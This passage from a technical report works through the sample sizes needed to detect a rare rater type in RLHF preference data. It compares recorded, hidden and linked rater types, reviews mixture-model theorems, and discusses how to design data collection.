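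One minority rater is too few to estimate the minority's preferences. If the minority type makes up a share $\pi = 0.01$ of raters, a sample of $n = 3{,}000$ raters contains thirty of them on average, but nearly half of such samples contain fewer. The number of minority raters has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n\pi}$, so the average has to be well above thirty to make a count of at least thirty very likely. With 3,950 raters, the average is 39.5, the standard deviation is 6.3, and the chance of getting at least thirty reaches 95%.

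### When the data record each rater's type

If the data record types, the developer can set the majority's answers aside. With $m$ minority answers to one comparison, the standard error of the estimated probability is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} = 246.$$

Only one answer in a hundred comes from the minority, so the developer needs $246/0.01 = 24{,}600$ answers in all. This total is proportional to $1/\pi$. The running example has too few answers, because its 100 minority raters answer only once each, which gives an interval of ±0.078.

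A reward model has to predict choices on many comparisons, including new ones. Suppose that the reward is linear in $d$ features, and let $x_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. For simplicity, let every comparison have a choice probability of 0.8 or 0.2, so that $p(1-p)$ is always 0.16. In a logistic regression on $m$ minority answers, the average variance of the fitted log-odds is then

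$$\frac1m \sum_i x_i^\top \Big(0.16 \sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big)^{-1} x_i = \frac{d}{0.16\,m}.$$

The sum reduces to the trace of a $d \times d$ identity matrix, which gives the factor of $d$. Near these probabilities, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by 0.16 times as much, so the variance of the fitted probability is $0.16\,d/m$. This is the single-comparison formula with $m$ replaced by $m/d$, so the requirement becomes $246d$ minority answers, or $24{,}600d$ answers in all, however many different comparisons they cover.

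Ten features would therefore take 246,000 answers. Experimenters generally take the features from the final layer of a frozen language model (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, *SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025). If that layer outputs 4,096 numbers, the formula gives about a million minority answers and 100 million in all. These numbers are probably too high, because people's preferences may differ along only a few directions, and developers can penalise large weights to keep the fit stable. Still, a published error bound depends on the number of features and minority answers in the same way. In the version that Mukherjee and colleagues give, which goes back to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023), a group's error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $N_u$ counts only that group's answers.

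### When types are hidden and each rater answers once

Now suppose that the data are anonymous. All that the answers to one comparison can reveal is the pooled chance of picking A,

$$q = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{maj}} + \pi\,p_{\text{min}} = 0.794.$$

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about an unknown quantity. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, and with $N$ answers the variance of a good estimate is about one divided by $N$ times the information. Changing $p_{\text{min}}$ changes $q$ only $\pi$ times as much, so the slope is $\pi/q$ when a rater picks A and $-\pi/(1-q)$ when a rater picks B. Squaring and averaging gives

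$$I(p_{\text{min}}) = q\,\frac{\pi^2}{q^2} + (1-q)\,\frac{\pi^2}{(1-q)^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The number of answers needed for the same ±0.05 is

$$N = \frac{1.96^2}{0.05^2\, I(p_{\text{min}})} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.794 \times 0.206}{0.05^2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 2{,}510{,}000.$$

The amount of data required is now proportional to $1/\pi^2$. One factor of $1/\pi$ arises, as before, because minority raters are rare. The other arises because the developer can no longer set aside the majority's answers. When $\pi = 0.01$, an error of 0.05 in the minority's probability changes the pooled probability by only 0.0005, and the developer has to detect that change despite the randomness in everyone's choices.

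An answer carries $\pi/(p_{\text{min}}(1-p_{\text{min}})) = 0.0625$ units of information on average if the rater's type is recorded and 0.0006 if it is not, so hiding the types loses 99% of the information. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (2026) does a similar calculation for data in which only some class labels are recorded. It starts from the information in complete labels, subtracts the loss from the missing ones and adds back any information in the pattern of missing labels.

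The same two scaling factors apply to clinical trials when a drug helps only patients with a certain biomarker. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) reviews formulas in which $k$ is the share of patients who can benefit. A targeted trial, which enrols only patients with the biomarker, must screen $1/k$ patients for each one it enrols. A trial that enrols everybody needs about $1/k^2$ times as many participants as the targeted trial if the drug does nothing for the other patients. With $k = 0.01$ and 246 patients in the targeted trial, the targeted trial would screen 24,600 patients and the untargeted trial would enrol 2.46 million, almost the same as the figures for raters.

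The figure of 2.5 million also assumes that the developer already knows the minority share and the majority's choice probability exactly. Rearranging the mixture formula shows how much depends on this:

$$p_{\text{min}} = \frac{q - 0.99\,p_{\text{maj}}}{0.01}.$$

If the developer believes the majority picks A with probability 0.799 instead of 0.8, the estimate for the minority rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the developer has the right value for the majority but believes the minority's share is 2%, the estimate becomes 0.5, which matches the coin-flipper population. A developer who knows neither quantity can't estimate $p_{\text{min}}$ from this comparison.

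With one anonymous answer from each of the 10,000 raters, the interval would be ±0.79, which is nearly useless for a probability. Features multiply the number of answers needed, as before, so a minority reward model with ten features would need about 25 million anonymous answers, even if the developer already had a perfect reward model for the majority.

### Sorting raters by several answers

Linked data let a developer judge each rater by a whole set of answers. Suppose each rater answers several different comparisons, and on each one a majority rater picks the majority's favourite with probability 0.8 and a minority rater picks it with probability 0.2. Before any answers, the odds that a rater belongs to the minority are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two types. An answer that the minority favours multiplies them by $0.8/0.2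 = 4$, and an answer that the majority favours divides them by 4. If a rater gives $k$ more answers of the minority's kind than of the majority's, then

$$\text{odds of minority} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 4^k = \frac{4^k}{99}.$$

A lead of three gives odds of 64 to 99, or a 39% chance that the rater belongs to the minority. A lead of four gives 256 to 99, or 72%. So a rater needs a net lead of four before "minority" becomes the better guess.

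With three comparisons, no rater can reach a lead of four. About 51 of the 100 minority raters will give the minority's answer all three times, but so will about 79 of the 9,900 majority raters ($9{,}900 \times 0.2^3 \approx 79$). Three answers per rater can be enough in principle to identify the types, but here they aren't enough to conclude that any particular rater is probably in the minority.

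Few raters in existing data give many more than that. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites 240,000 votes from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models. The votes came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Some users must have voted more often, but these enthusiasts may not have the same mix of types as everyone else.

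With ten comparisons, a lead of four means at least seven answers typical of the minority. Under the binomial distribution, a minority rater has an 87.9% chance of reaching this lead and a majority rater has a 0.086% chance. Among 10,000 raters, the rule therefore identifies about 88 of the 100 minority raters and wrongly labels about $9{,}900 \times 0.00086 \approx 9$ majority raters as minority.

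The prior odds matter a great deal here. The main method in Lyu and Gu (2025), *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery*, assigns each person to the hidden group under which their answers are most likely. A variant also takes the groups' sizes into account, as the calculation above does. If the developer ignored group size and classified anyone with six or more of the minority's answers as a minority rater, they would correctly identify 97 minority raters but misclassify 63 majority raters. Almost 40% of the supposed minority would then have the opposite preferences.

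Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rule finds minority raters. Calling everybody a majority rater gives an error rate of only 1%, compared with 0.2% for the ten-comparison rule. In a simulation in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), one of two classes contained 10% of respondents. Even with 50 questions per person, the classification error stayed between 9.1% and 10.1%, about the same as if everyone had been put in the larger class.

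A short bound shows how many comparisons reliable sorting takes. For each pattern of answers, the best rule chooses the likelier type and is wrong with the smaller of the two joint probabilities. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Summing over all patterns of $J$ answers, where one type gives a certain answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, gives

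$$P(\text{mistake}) \le \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\Big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\Big)^J.$$

In the running example, the term in brackets is 0.8. To keep mistakes below a tenth of the number of minority raters, the right-hand side must be at most $0.1\pi$, which takes 21 comparisons per rater. The bound is conservative, since a direct binomial count gives 14. But it shows that the number of comparisons needed per rater grows only logarithmically as the minority becomes rarer. Reducing the minority share from 1% to 0.1% raises the bound from 21 to 26.

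Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) prove in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that no method can make the error fall at a faster exponential rate. They studied workers who label items such as images, but their result also applies here, with comparisons in place of workers and raters in place of items.

### Using uncertain raters

A developer doesn't have to decide every rater's type to estimate what the minority wants. A mixture model can weight each rater's answers by the probability that the rater belongs to the minority, so that even a 39% chance contributes something. To see how much, pick one comparison and use the rater's other answers as evidence of type. Let $a$ be the share of all raters who belong to the minority and gave a certain pattern of other answers, and let $b$ be the corresponding share for the majority. The information about $p_{\text{min}}$ on the chosen comparison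 is

$$I = \sum_{\text{patterns}} a^2\left(\frac{1}{0.8a + 0.2b} + \frac{1}{0.2a+0.8b}\right).$$

The two denominators are the share of raters who show the pattern and then give the minority's answer, and the share who show it and then give the majority's answer. The calculation is the same as for anonymous answers, but done separately for each pattern.

With three answers per rater, the most useful pattern is two other answers that both favour the minority, for which $a = 0.01 \times 0.64 = 0.0064$ and $b = 0.99 \times 0.04 = 0.0396$. This pattern contributes 0.00438, and the remaining patterns add only 0.00020. Dividing $1.96^2/0.05^2 = 1{,}537$ by the total of 0.00458 gives about 335,000 raters. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other numbers of answers, with the share and all the other choice probabilities again treated as known.

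| Answers per rater | Raters needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,510,000 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 335,000 | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 98,000 | 490,000 |
| 10 | 34,600 | 346,000 |
| 1, with the type recorded | 24,600 | 24,600 |

When each rater gives ten answers, hidden types require only 40% more raters than recorded types, so the requirement is again close to the $1/\pi$ rule. The data also give the same precision on all ten comparisons. If 90,000 people had all answered the same three comparisons, the interval would have been about ±0.10. But LM Arena's users mostly judged different prompts, so a developer would have to connect their votes through a reward model's features.

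When every answer helps to fit the same $d$ feature weights, the number of raters needed at ten answers each becomes roughly $3{,}460d$. The 10,000 raters in the running example, with ten answers each, could therefore fit a minority reward model with about three features at this precision. Recording the raters' types would raise that to four.

### Telling opposed raters from coin-flippers

Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish a population with 100 opposed raters from one with 200 coin-flippers, but the difference is small. If A is scored as +1 and B as −1, the expected product of a rater's two answers is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for both majority and opposed raters, and zero for coin-flippers. The population average is therefore 0.36 with opposed raters and $0.98 \times 0.36 = 0.3528$ with coin-flippers, since 98% of raters in that population are majority raters.

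Saravanan and colleagues give the variance of the average product over $n$ pairs as $(1-\nu^2)/n$, where $\nu$ is its expected value. Here $1-\nu^2$ is about 0.873. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if that difference is $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors, so

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.873}{0.0072^2} \approx 132{,}000 \text{ pairs}.$$

This calculation treats the pooled mean as known. It also discards evidence by looking only at whether the two answers agree, because opposed raters tend to pick B both times. BB pairs make up 4.60% of all pairs with opposed raters and 4.42% with coin-flippers. A test that counts AA, BB and mixed pairs separately needs about 67,000 pairs, but 10,000 raters who each repeat one question once supply only 10,000.

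Asking each rater different questions requires much less data. Suppose every rater answers ten different comparisons. If the minority prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers, about 96 in 10,000 raters will give the less popular answer at least seven times. If the minority answers at random, about 43 will, because only 17% of random answerers reach seven by chance. A sample of about 2,000 raters, or 20,000 answers, would distinguish the two cases with 80% power. However, majority raters who share a few unusual tastes could also reach seven.

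### When the types are closer together

The running example makes the problem easier by assuming that the two rater types are very different. The next table keeps the minority share at 1% but makes the types more similar. The row for sorting raters by type uses the bound above, with mistakes kept below a tenth of the number of minority raters.

| Chance of picking A (majority / minority) | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
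|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, type recorded, one answer each | 24,600 | 32,300 | 36,900 |
| Raters, type hidden, one answer each | 2.5 million | 3.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Raters, type hidden, ten answers each | 34,600 | 119,000 | 1.0 million |
| Net lead needed to call a rater minority | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Comparisons per rater for reliable sorting | 21 | 53 | 226 |
| Repeated pairs to rule out coin-flippers | 132,000 | 750,000 | 12 million |

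Distance matters a great deal when the developer has to infer each rater's type from the answers, but hardly at all in the first two rows, where the developer knows either each rater's type or everything except the minority's probability. At 0.6 and 0.4, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.5, and even ten answers recover little of the information lost by hiding the types. The number of repeated pairs grows fastest, roughly as the fourth power of the inverse distance, because the expected product is proportional to the square of a rater's average score, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that product.

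The number of features does not directly affect the last three rows. It affects sorting indirectly, because the factor of 4 in the odds comes from choice probabilities that the developer must estimate, and those estimates are less precise when the model has more features.

Large-sample formulas like these also become less reliable as the types get closer. *Weak separation in mixture models and implications for principal stratification* (2016) points out that when only the two components' means are unknown, the Fisher information about their difference falls to zero as the difference does. A seemingly large sample can then be too small for the formulas to apply. *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures* (2026) reports that the estimated means and shares can be heavily biased in small and medium-sized samples when the true means are too close. If a rare type's preferences differ only mildly,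 the sample needed could therefore be well above the figures given here.

### Requirements by minority share

The final table again uses choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and varies the minority share. The three rows marked ±0.05 are for one comparison. A reward model with $d$ features requires $d$ times the values in the two one-answer rows and roughly $d/10$ times those in the ten-answer row.

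| Minority share | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters for a 95% chance of one minority rater | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Raters for a 95% chance of thirty | 390 | 790 | 3,950 | 39,500 |
| Raters for ±0.05, type recorded, one answer each | 2,460 | 4,920 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| Raters for ±0.05, type hidden, one answer each | 29,600 | 109,000 | 2.5 million | 246 million |
| Raters for ±0.05, type hidden, ten answers each | 2,830 | 5,950 | 34,600 | 498,000 |
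| Net lead needed to call a rater minority | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Minority raters found among 10,000, ten answers each | 967 of 1,000 | 440 of 500 | 88 of 100 | 7 of 10 |
| Majority raters mistaken for minority | 57 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Repeated pairs to rule out coin-flippers | 1,400 | 5,400 | 132,000 | 13 million |

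## What theorems and simulations say about sample size

The sample sizes calculated so far are close to minimums because they treat the minority share and most of the choice probabilities as known. A developer has to estimate all of these from the same data. Several published theorems give a number of raters or comparisons that is enough to do so, which is an upper bound on the sample size needed. Lower bounds, which prove that no method can succeed with less data, are far smaller for rare types.

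Below, $n$ is the number of responses, $r$ the number of types, $N$ the number of raters and $\pi_{\min}$ the share of the smallest type.

### Upper bounds for linked comparisons

Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, prove a bound that depends explicitly on the smallest share. Multinomial logit is the economists' name for the Bradley-Terry model extended to choices among more than two options. The developer fixes a list of $M$ pairs of responses, and each rater answers $\ell$ of them, drawn at random. The method recovers each type's share and choice probabilities from how often pairs and triples of answers occur together in the same rater, a larger version of the three-answer calculation described earlier. It then converts each type's choice probabilities into rewards.

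Score each answer as +1 or −1, and let $p_k$ be the list of type $k$'s average scores on the $M$ pairs. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_r$ be the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix $\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k p_k^\top$. To estimate every share to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{C\, r M^4 \log(M/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}\,\lambda_1^2\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{\ell^2} + \frac{\lambda_1}{\ell M} + \frac{r^4\lambda_1^4}{\lambda_r^5}\right),$$

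where $C$ is a constant that Oh and Shah don't specify.

The smallest share also affects $\lambda_r$. Average scores lie between −1 and 1, so $\lambda_r$ can't exceed $\pi_{\min} M$, and the last term adds at least five more factors of $1/\pi_{\min}$. With everything else held fixed, the bound eventually grows at least as fast as $1/\pi_{\min}^6$. Keeping the relative error in each type's preferences fixed adds a seventh factor. At that rate, going from a 10% minority to a 1% minority multiplies the bound on the number of raters by a million or more.

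Most of this growth probably comes from the proof rather than the problem itself. Suppose every rater answers three comparisons, with choice probabilities of 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority. The covariance between two answers reveals the minority. Estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 4,100 raters for a 10% minority and 220,000 for a 1% minority, or about 50 times as many.

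The theorem also has conditions that a rare type strains. One is that the list of pairs must be long enough:

$$M \ge C' r^{3.5} \mu^6 \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_r}\right)^{4.5},$$

where $C'$ is another unspecified constant and $\mu$, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the differences between types are spread over the pairs. If a 1% minority has preferences as strong as the majority's but unrelated to them, $\lambda_1/\lambda_r$ is about 99. Even with $C'$ and $\mu$ both equal to 1, the list would need more than ten billion pairs, which takes about 150,000 responses.

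The theorem also requires the matrix to have $r$ nonzero eigenvalues. Exactly opposed types violate this condition, because then $p_2 = -p_1$ and the matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The theorem therefore does not apply to the opposed minority in the running example, even though three answers per rater are enough to identify it.

Oh and Shah's result is much better when the types are of similar size. If every share is near $1/r$ and the types are sufficiently different, a constant times $r^{3.5} n^3 (\log n)^4$ raters are enough. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, reduce the dependence on the number of responses from $n^3$ to roughly $n$, counting comparisons per type. They group the raters, then fit one Bradley-Terry model to each group. They group raters by their net wins, which are, for each response, the number of times the rater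 preferred it minus the number of times the rater rejected it. These $n$ numbers are much less noisy than the full list of up to $n(n-1)/2$ answers, and they preserve most of the distance between types.

Wu and colleagues assume that all types are equally large. When there are at least as many raters as responses, their condition for sorting works out at

$$256\, r^2 \log n\, (\log N)^2 \text{ comparisons per rater.}$$

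When the $r$ types are equally common, each has a share of $1/r$, so this requirement grows as the inverse square of the share. The constant is too large for the formula to be useful in planning. For 10,000 raters split equally between two types, the formula requires about 600,000 comparisons per rater, using natural logarithms. The direct count for the running example was 14, although that count treated the choice probabilities as known.

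The guarantee also suits types of equal size better than rare ones. It allows a fraction $1/\log N$ of each group to be misplaced, which is 11% for 10,000 raters. Wu and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit tolerates a few misplaced raters, so these errors do little harm when the groups are equal in size. But that fraction of a 9,900-rater majority is about 1,075 people, and if they were all placed in the minority's group, they would outnumber its 100 real members by more than ten to one.

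### Upper bounds for anonymous choices and for rankings

*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) studies raters who each make one anonymous choice from two or three responses. For two types of equal size, it gives an algorithm that recovers both reward functions from a number of choice probabilities proportional to $n$. The algorithm needs the probabilities themselves, not a sample of choices, so this is the number of questions about the population rather than the number of raters.

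Their proof fails when the shares are unequal, and they show why with two populations. Let a response's weight be $e$ raised to its reward, so that raters pick each response with probability proportional to its weight. Every response has weight 1 except X, whose weight differs by rater type.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of X for two-thirds of raters | 4/9 | 4 |
| Weight of X for one-third of raters | 64 | 0 |
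| Pooled chance of picking X from two responses | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| From three | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| From four | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Two populations can look identical in choices among two or three responses, even though the smaller rater type almost always picks X in one and never picks it in the other. Knowing each type's share doesn't help tell them apart, because the shares are the same in both. Only choices among four responses differ, by 2.3 percentage points when the minority is one-third of raters.

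Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, proves that such coincidences occur only in a set of cases with measure zero. Tang also shows that if raters choose from all $n$ responses, or all but one, about $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ actual choices are enough to estimate every weight to a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For two equal types, Tang shows that choices from sets of two and three responses are enough.

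The result for unequal types is hard to use because nobody can carefully compare a hundred long responses at once. It also assumes the minority share is known and fixed, and includes the share's effect in a constant it doesn't state. That constant must matter when the type is rare, because the number of anonymous choices needed grows at least as $1/\pi^2$, as in the earlier calculations. Tang adds that it isn't clear how to estimate an unknown share efficiently.

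Tang also had to assume that, for some number of responses, choice probabilities always determine both types. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, seem to justify this assumption for four responses. They prove that choices among two, three and four responses identify any two different types. The same is true if raters instead rank their top three responses or rank four in full. Zhao and Xia don't say how many raters this takes.

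The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks a favourite from all the responses, then a favourite from the rest, and so on, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight. One ranking therefore contains several choices by the same person, so it is a form of linked data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that full rankings of four or more responses identify any two types, but that $r$ types are not always identifiable with fewer than $2r$ responses. A well-known earlier analysis had found four voting blocs in an Irish election from rankings of five candidates. Because five is less than $2 \times 4$, a different set of four blocs might fit the votes equally well.

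Zhao, Piech and Xia also show that their estimates approach the truth as the number of rankings grows, but they give no rate of convergence. Their proof assumes that the parameters, including the estimated share, stay above a fixed positive number.

Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, give what they describe as the first error bounds for a finite number of full rankings. They assume equal shares, and that the types disagree on only some of the responses. If enough responses are in dispute, the error is at most about

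$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2\, n \log n}{N}},$$

apart from a constant and a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$. This is the usual square-root rate, at which four times as many raters halve the error. If too few responses are in dispute, part of the bound stays the same however many raters there are, because the method keeps putting some of them in the wrong group.

| Result | Data from each rater | Shares allowed | Enough data, up to constants | Power of $1/\pi_{\min}$ |
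|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Shah | Several linked comparisons | Any | $r^{3.5}n^3(\log n)^4$ raters, if shares are similar | At least 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Many linked comparisons | Equal | $r^2 \log n\,(\log N)^2$ comparisons per rater | Not covered |
| Chierichetti and colleagues | One choice from 2 or 3 | Two equal types | About $n$ exact probabilities | Not covered |
| Tang | One choice from $n$ or $n-1$ | Two types, share known | $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ choices | Not stated |
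| Zhao, Piech and Xia | One full ranking | Two types, any fixed share | No rate | Not stated |
| Nguyen and Zhang | One full ranking | Equal | $r^2 n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ rankings | Not covered |

### Why similar types converge slowly

Even the square-root rate can fail when two types have similar preferences. Suppose each rater answers three comparisons and, within a type, the chance of picking A is the same on all three. The three populations below all have an average chance of picking A of 0.79 and the same variance between raters.

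| Minority share | Minority's chance of A | Majority's chance of A | Raters who pick A twice out of two | Three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.820 | 62.50% | 49.517% |
| 10% | 0.700 | 0.800 | 62.50% | 49.510% |
| 1% | 0.491 | 0.793 | 62.50% | 49.491% |

Two answers per rater can't distinguish these populations at all. With three answers per rater, a developer needs about a million raters for an 80% chance of telling the 10% minority from the 1% minority, and about seven million for the same chance of telling the 50% minority from the 10% minority. Both figures are for a test at the 5% level and assume the developer already knows the average and the variance.

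The populations differ only in their third moment, which is proportional to the cube of the distance between the types. Halving every distance therefore reduces the difference to one eighth of its size, so detecting it takes 64 times as many raters.

*Minimax rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015), by Heinrich and Kahn, proves a general version. Let $F(x,\theta)$ be the chance that a rater of a type with parameter $\theta$ gives a result of at most $x$, such as picking A at most $x$ times out of ten. A population $G$ is a list of types with their shares, and $F(x,G)$ is the average of $F(x,\theta)$ weighted by those shares. The transportation distance $W(G_1,G_2)$ is the least total movement that turns one population into the other, where moving a share $s$ of the raters by a distance $t$ counts as $st$.

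The theorem allows populations of up to $m$ types. It assumes that $F$ has $2m$ sufficiently smooth derivatives in $\theta$, and that $F$ and these derivatives, taken at different values of $\theta$, are linearly independent. This second assumption is called strong identifiability. Then for any population $G_0$ with exactly $m_0$ types, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

$$\sup_x \big|F(x,G_1) - F(x,G_2)\big| \;>\; \delta\, W(G_1,G_2)^{\,2m-2m_0+1}$$

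for any two different populations $G_1$ and $G_2$ that have at most $m$ types and are close enough to $G_0$.

If there are two well-separated types, then $m = m_0 = 2$ and the exponent is 1, so the estimated population approaches the true one at the same rate as the observed distribution of answers, $N^{-1/2}$. If the two types nearly coincide, the population is close to one with a single type, so $m_0 = 1$. The exponent is then 3, as in the table, and the guaranteed rate falls to $N^{-1/6}$. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) gives $N^{-1/(4m-2)}$ as the best rate that any method can guarantee over all populations of up to $m$ types. For three types that rate is $N^{-1/10}$, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many raters.

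Other papers report faster rates because they keep the true population fixed while the sample grows. Jiahua Chen began this line of work in 1995. Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, prove a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ when a researcher fits the right number of types and $N^{-1/4}$ when the researcher fits too many. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) notes that the constant in such results depends on the population, so they don't bound the worst-case error, which a developer with a fixed budget and an unknown minority has reason to care about.

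None of these rates applies when each rater makes only one choice between two options. The chance of picking A is then $\theta$, whose second derivative is zero, so strong identifiability fails.

The transportation distance also gives little weight to a rare type. In the running example, deleting the minority moves 1% of the raters by 0.6, a distance of 0.006. An estimate can therefore be very close to the true population by this measure and still omit the minority. To know the minority's choice probability to within 0.05, a developer would need an error in this distance below 0.0005.

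### Simulations with small types

Simulations could show how methods behave at realistic sample sizes, but those accompanying these theorems rarely include small types. Zhao, Piech and Xia simulated two types ranking four responses, and drew one type's share uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared their method, which matches the observed frequencies of certain rankings, with an EM algorithm on up to 2,000 rankings. Their method was much faster, and more accurate above 1,000 rankings. The EM algorithm's error didn't fall with more data, perhaps because they stopped it after 10 or 20 steps.

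They then ran their method on up to 45,000 rankings, repeated the experiment 50,000 times, and found that the average error kept falling. But when a type's share is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the smaller type has a share of 1% or less in only 2% of data sets, so the method could fail on all of these without much effect on the average. Nguyen and Zhang's simulations used equal shares throughout and 100 responses, only five of which were in dispute. All four methods they compared were quite accurate when there were few types.

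The latent class simulation described earlier, with a smallest class of 10%, is closer to the problem. Its classification error was about what a developer would get by ignoring that class.

A direct calculation for a 1% minority suggests what a simulation would find. With 10,000 raters who each answer the same three comparisons, the covariance between two answers is 0.0036, with a standard error of 0.0017. In about one sample in twenty, at least one of the three covariances would be zero or negative, and the two-type formulas would give no sensible answer. In the other samples, the ratio that determines the minority share would have a standard error about as large as the ratio itself. More answers per rater would help a great deal, as in the earlier calculations.

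### From fixed lists of responses to neural reward models

As a minority type gets rarer, the lower limits on sample size grow much more slowly than the upper bounds. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that any method needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to $n$ to estimate the rewards of a single type. If only a share $\pi$ of comparisons come from that type, the total must be at least proportional to $n/\pi$, even when the data record everyone's type. For anonymous data, the dependence on $\pi$ rises to $1/\pi^2$. Going from a 10% minority to a 1% minority multiplies the minimum by 10 when types are recorded and by 100 when data are anonymous, but it multiplies Oh and Shah's bound by at least a million. The number of comparisons needed for linked data is probably much nearer the minimum, but no theorem described here proves this.

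Another, more basic difficulty in applying any of these theorems to a reward model for language is that they give each response its own reward, with no shared features, and assume that raters compare responses from one fixed list. Oh and Shah require a chain of compared pairs to link any two responses on the list. Raters of language models compare two answers to the same prompt and almost never answers to different prompts, so the data break up into thousands of unconnected pieces. Each piece may contain only two responses, too few for most of the results above.

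A neural reward model learns features that apply to every prompt, so what a minority rater prefers on one prompt is evidence about what they prefer on the next. This should reduce the amount of data required, but it also removes the structure on which the proofs depend. In their September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry models in which a neural network computes the reward from features, but these models have one reward function for all raters. For models that combine features with differences between raters, they write that "many of the corresponding statistical foundations remain largely open". The newest work they list on learning mixtures of Bradley-Terry and related models is from 2023.

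All these theorems also assume that raters of the same type have identical rewards. A real majority contains many smaller differences, and with enough data a mixture model may use its second type to fit one of those instead of the minority, since a mild difference among 9,900 people can affect the fit more than a sharp one involving 100. For now, a developer would learn more by adding an artificial 1% minority to their own data and testing how many raters their own reward model needs to detect it.

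## Collecting data so that a rare type can be seen

The amount of data needed to detect a rare rater type depends heavily on decisions the developer makes before any rater answers a question. A developer may need millions of comparisons when working with inherited, anonymous data, but far fewer when they plan the study around the minority.

### Identifiers and comparisons per rater

The easiest step is to store a rater number with every answer, so that each person's answers can be linked. HH, a set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, lacks these numbers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, or about 1,470 each. That would be plenty for sorting raters by type if the published data showed who gave each answer. Each rater also has to keep the same number from one session to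 the next. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes a hate-speech data set that records only sessions, so one returning rater may look like two people.

Identifiers also let researchers go back to the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate language models' responses in live conversations, and gave each person a pseudonymous number. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, recruited 530 of them again and linked their new judgements to the old ones. A developer could use the same approach to question suspected minority raters further, although at the same return rate only about 35 of 100 would come back. The main drawback of identifiers is the risk to privacy, because someone with unusual views and a detailed profile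 is easier to identify. PRISM's terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants.

The developer must next decide how many comparisons to give each rater. Suppose the budget covers 20,000 answers. If 20,000 raters answer once each, about 200 of them belong to a 1% minority, but nobody can tell which. If 1,000 raters answer 20 times each, the developer can identify the minority raters fairly reliably, but there are only about ten of them. If the budget is too small both to include enough minority raters and to identify them, dividing the answers differently won't help.

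Long sessions also tire people, and analysts tend to discard raters who leave early. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) excludes anyone who supplied fewer than 20 labels. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so the same rule would discard at least half of PRISM's raters. If minority raters stop sooner, perhaps because none of the responses suits them, the rule removes them at a higher rate.

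### Comparisons on which the types differ

A common block is a set of comparisons that every rater answers. Without one, a developer can compare two raters only through a reward model's features. PRISM has no common block, because its raters wrote their own prompts.

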